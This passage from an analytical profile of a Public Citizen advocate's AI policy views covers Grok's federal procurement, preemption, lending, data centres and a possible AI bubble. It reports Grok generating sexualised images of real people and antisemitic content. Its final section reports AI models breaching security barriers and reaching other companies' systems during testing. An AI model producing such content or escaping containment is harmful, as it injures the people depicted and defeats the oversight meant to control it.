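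The idea then reached the Senate through the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency. Senate Republicans released a new text of the bill on 22 July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) listed AI innovation labs among the additions. A coalition of 78 groups asked Senate leaders to remove the labs, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026). Consumer Federation of America (2026) went further and called the provision another attempt to preempt state AI laws. H.R. 4801 as introduced would not support that charge, so the charge depends on whether the Senate's wording reached beyond federal rules.

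This was the kind of manoeuvre Branch had objected to in the defence bill, attaching a contested AI measure to unrelated legislation. Senators planned a first procedural vote on the CLARITY Act for 15 September 2026, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). Disputes over rewards for holding stablecoins, illicit finance and Trump's cryptocurrency wealth had held up the bill.

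## What does he say about other AI and technology issues?

Apart from preemption, Branch has put most of his effort into getting Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, out of the federal government. He has written at least three articles about it. He discusses lending, jobs, data centres and a possible AI bubble mainly in his December 2025 testimony, which covers each subject in a few pages and relies on other people's research.

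### Grok in the federal government

In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. The price lasts until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). GSA (2025) described the deal as providing secure access to advanced AI and said xAI would provide training.

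Branch argues that the deal breaks the Trump administration's own rules. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" directs agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require them to stop using a system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. The coalition that wrote to OMB that August based its case on Trump's order, though Axios (2025) reported that most of its member groups disliked much of his agenda.

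In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025), an article for Tech Policy Press, Branch listed Grok's record of Holocaust denial, climate misinformation and racist statements. He also quoted Musk's complaint that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed at a Senate hearing that Grok's antisemitic answers were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to prevent. Branch thought this should have stopped the government from deploying Grok. But Kratsios was judging examples of Grok's answers, and did not find that Grok itself failed to comply with the order.

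Grok's record got much worse at the end of December 2025, when users found that it would turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The coalition's third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), reported about one nonconsensual image a minute on 28 December. In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026), written for Lawfare, Branch used an estimate of three million images over a few days, which is about 200 a minute even if spread over ten days. The two estimates probably cover different days or count different things, but either is high enough to support his argument.

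Branch made his legal argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, a January 2026 essay for a Yale Journal on Regulation blog. He wrote that agencies can't treat an approval as permanent, so when new evidence of serious risk emerges, they must suspend a system while they review it. He said they would need no new law to do this, and that a suspension would not presume that xAI had done anything wrong.

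It seems clear that agencies may suspend Grok, but it is harder to say whether they must, because that depends on the risk in their own use of it. A civil servant using Grok to summarise a report poses a different risk from a stranger on X asking it to undress someone, and the Pentagon uses a version adapted for government. Branch answers that a model people can misuse so easily is not under control, and that xAI has not published tests that outsiders could verify.

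He also answered three objections in the essay:

- To the charge that a suspension would hurt American innovation, he replied that it would affect the government's use of one product.
- To the charge of censoring a chatbot that conservatives like, he replied that agencies routinely drop suppliers for poor safety or performance.
- To the complaint that every language model has flaws, he replied that other models' failures don't excuse Grok's.

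The last reply is the weakest because an agency choosing between models has to compare them. Branch had compared them himself in October, when he called Grok an outlier among mainstream models.

His best evidence is that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons safety, was testing Grok for drafting and summarising documents while the Energy Department's own inventory still listed the required pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". That order of events is a problem regardless of how biased Grok is.

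In his testimony, Branch called the Grok purchase an example of politicised procurement, in which political alignment replaces independent testing. He warned that people may stop trusting the government's AI systems, that a contract can give a favoured company practical immunity from regulation, that agencies may find a bad system expensive to remove once they depend on it, and that other governments may copy the low standard.

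The clearest sign that policy disputes can decide these purchases is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". The dispute doesn't prove that Musk received a favour. It does suggest that agencies can remove an AI system when ordered to, though Trump gave them months to do it.

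Meanwhile, Grok's use in government has grown. On 31 August 2026 it went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal intended for more than three million people, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. An official said the department wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock". SecureWorld (2026) summarised the argument that having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less exposed to any one company's business or legal troubles.

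This is a good reason to have several suppliers, but not to include Grok among them. The portal's security clearance concerns the protection of sensitive unclassified data, not accuracy or bias, so it doesn't settle whether Grok should be included either. When asked whether staff could use the portal's tools for targeting or intelligence analysis, a Pentagon official did not address those uses, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

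In July 2026 Branch signed Public Citizen's *Freedom of Information Act Request*, which asked OMB for any completed review of Grok. To the group's knowledge, OMB had published none. If a favourable review exists, releasing it would be the simplest way to answer him. The next obvious decision is whether to renew the 42-cent deal when it expires in March 2027. GSA said in September that it is renewing its expiring AI agreements "where appropriate".

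A good review might not satisfy Public Citizen. In its first letter, the coalition said that no large language model should be trusted for government use until Congress passes strong AI legislation (Public Citizen (2025)). In his essay, Branch asked only for a pause until Grok was shown to meet basic standards.

### Civil rights and lending

Branch told the committee that for AI to be fair, developers should test a system for discriminatory results before they release it, regulators and the people affected should be able to examine how it makes decisions, and people should have a legal remedy when it violates their civil rights.

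He said these principles already govern credit, employment, housing and voting, which is only partly true. The civil rights laws he cited forbid discrimination, but they don't generally require a software developer to test a product before release. The paper he footnoted for the testing duty is about a different problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a computer too readily.

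The Trump administration's order treats some efforts to prevent biased results as "ideological biases or social agendas". Branch replied that equal protection is the law, not an ideology. But since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that unequal results alone don't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The rules against unequal results come from statutes, which Congress can change.

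A lender's model that never sees an applicant's race might still reject more Black applicants because it uses postcodes. Branch would want the developer to find and correct this before release. A critic would say that the correction itself takes race into account. Branch didn't address that objection, which is more serious than the one he answered. His position is also a little awkward, since he condemns the order on civil rights but relies on it against Grok.

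In finance, he worries most that a bank using AI can refuse thousands of loans in seconds without a clear explanation or a real chance to appeal. Federal law already entitles a rejected borrower to the specific reasons, but a lender using a very complex model may not know the true reason, so its explanation could be useless.

He also warned about herding, in which many investors make the same trade at once. If several funds use similar models and the same data, a fall in prices could lead one to sell, which pushes prices down further and prompts the others to sell. Branch pointed out that high-speed trading had already contributed to sudden crashes, but he gave no example of one that newer AI models had caused. Exchanges halt trading after sharp falls, which limits the damage but doesn't stop the first wave of selling.

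His last concern was that banks increasingly depend on the same few suppliers of cloud computing, chips and AI models. An outage at one supplier could disrupt many banks at once. However, a small bank that ran its own servers might well have more outages. The Pentagon's policy of using several suppliers is one answer to the dependence on a few, though Branch objects to one of the Pentagon's suppliers.

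### Data centres and workers

Citing a February 2025 Wall Street Journal report, Branch told the committee that the largest data centres employ only about 100 to 200 people once they are running. He said a Walmart superstore employs more. His source for that comparison is a 2013 Slate column, which his footnote dates to 2025.

The figure leaves out construction jobs, which Branch acknowledged but called temporary, and it doesn't measure tax revenue. A county could do well from a data centre that employs few people but pays full property tax. His complaint is strongest where officials gave up the tax to get the jobs. If a county waived $100 million for a site with 150 permanent staff, it would have given up about $670,000 in tax for each permanent job.

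He also objected that households may end up paying for the power lines and plants that data centres need. Beller and colleagues, including Branch, wanted energy regulators to oversee data centres to keep them from unfairly raising other customers' rates.

Employers use AI to monitor staff, set schedules, score performance and decide whom to hire or dismiss. Branch objected that workers usually can't inspect these systems or challenge the results. He doubted that retraining would help enough people, because AI threatens the entry-level jobs they would normally move up from. One of his sources on retraining was a 2017 McKinsey report, which is too old to be of much use on generative AI. He and his colleagues proposed requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and giving workers the right to bargain collectively over automation.

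### An AI bubble

Branch put more weight on circular financing than on any other sign of a bubble. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in sales and the developer looks like a fast-growing business, although no outside customer has paid for anything. "Neighbors who do each other's washing isn't a viable economy", he told the committee. He added that companies were borrowing heavily, which would increase their losses if prices fell.

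Such deals can be legitimate. The chips exist, the chipmaker owns a share of the developer, and suppliers in other industries also help customers buy their products. The deals become a problem if the developer never earns enough from outside customers to justify the spending. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI makes its users more productive.

Branch said that generative AI's effect on productivity was modest and inconsistent, and in many sectors "statistically indistinguishable from zero". His main source was an April 2024 paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, which forecasts AI's effects over the next decade and does not measure the effects of later models. He also cited it for the claim that even optimistic estimates are small, though other economists have forecast much larger effects.

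By late 2026 the models had improved so much that this evidence was out of date as a guide to what AI could do. He could still be right about productivity, because companies can take years to reorganise their work around even a very capable system. But an effect near zero in 2025 is also what one would expect early in such a change, so it is weak evidence of a bubble.

He wanted Congress to rule out a bailout in advance. He said the government should not give guarantees, support private lenders or take over the debts of abandoned data centres. The reasoning is sound, since investors who expect a rescue will take bigger risks.

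The promise would be hard to keep. Branch warned that a crash could hurt workers' pension plans and towns that had helped to build data centres. If that happened, Congress would be under great pressure to act. A later Congress could also abandon the promise. Helping the pensioners and towns directly, while letting the investors lose their money, would fit his principle better than doing nothing.

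### The "AI race", enforcement and prices

In his 2026 interview for Public Citizen's members, Branch rejected the idea that national security depends on "winning the AI race". He argued that consumers don't have access to defence-level AI, so rules for consumer products needn't weaken the military. He also argued that the economy depends less on AI development than lawmakers think, and said many countries with AI regulations were doing at least as well as the United States.

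The first reason looks weaker since August, when the Pentagon gave its staff adapted versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The same companies supply the public and the military, so a rule about how they develop models could affect both. Branch didn't name the countries he meant in the second reason, and their growth could have many other causes. His more modest claim, that the United States can have both strong consumer protection and a leading AI industry, doesn't depend on either reason.

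He returned to the subject when Ralph Nader interviewed him in February 2026. He said that some members of Congress sincerely believe in a race with China, but that AI companies also spend money to support candidates who favour deregulation. He repeated his comparison with the early social media companies.

Asked in the members' newsletter what he would change with a magic wand, Branch said he wanted stronger enforcement by federal and state governments against companies that harm people or undermine democratic institutions. In his work on Grok, he likewise mostly asks officials to apply existing rules.

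Branch said that pricing based on personal data was one of the things that kept him up at night. An airline, for example, might work out from someone's browsing that they have to travel to a funeral and charge them more for the same seat. Defenders of the practice usually argue that companies can also use such data to offer discounts to people who would otherwise not buy. That may be true, but customers can't easily tell whether they are being offered a discount or charged more. Branch gave no evidence of how common the practice is.

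### Children and scams

Branch's fullest statement on AI and crime is Public Citizen's *Congress Must Stay Vigilant on AI Enabled Crime*, which he sent to a House subcommittee after the Senate rejected the moratorium in 2025. He described criminals who make fake sexual images of teenagers and then demand money from them or their parents, and scams that use cloned voices. In one scam, a woman in Arizona received a ransom demand in what she believed was her sobbing daughter's voice.

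He wanted Congress to hold AI developers accountable when people use their tools to commit crimes, "especially" if the developers had failed to take reasonable precautions such as independent audits. The word "especially" leaves it unclear whether developers who took those precautions would also be liable. If so, they could have to pay for crimes they had no practical way to prevent. Limiting liability to careless developers would be much easier to defend, and would still cover a company that ignored repeated warnings.

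He thinks xAI is such a company. In his Lawfare article, Branch cited a finding by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, that Grok had sexually explicit conversations with teenage users. He also noted that in February 2025, months before the worst of the image scandal, Musk had invited people to post their most "unhinged" Grok results. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, responded to Grok's antisemitic posts with *Generative AI Output Oversight*, which accepted that lawmakers had valid concerns but warned against overly broad regulation. That warning applies more to a general liability law than to suspending one government contract.

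### Catastrophic risk

Branch has said little about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He came closest in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, he said that the companies' own systems had already "breached security barriers and attacked other companies". He argued that a threat serious enough for urgent government action also called for binding rules and independent oversight.

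Branch's statement did not mention that the incidents happened during security testing. They still support his call for oversight, because a test that reaches another company's systems has failed to contain the model. The charge of hypocrisy is less useful, since hospitals and water systems need protection whether or not the companies that raised the alarm have behaved well.

Branch also accused the companies of spending millions on lobbyists to weaken AI rules. Public Citizen's one-in-four figure shows how common lobbying on AI is in Washington, but not how much of their time lobbyists spend on it or which side they are on. Some presumably want more regulation.

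Public Citizen has since gone further than Branch has in his own name. In September it published *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*, a response to six more incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. On 12 November it joined the suit to stop five AI developers from building advanced systems that spread the means to make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks (Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026)). These are his employer's positions, and he may not share them. In February he wrote that a serious strategy for governing AI "is not about slowing technological progress".
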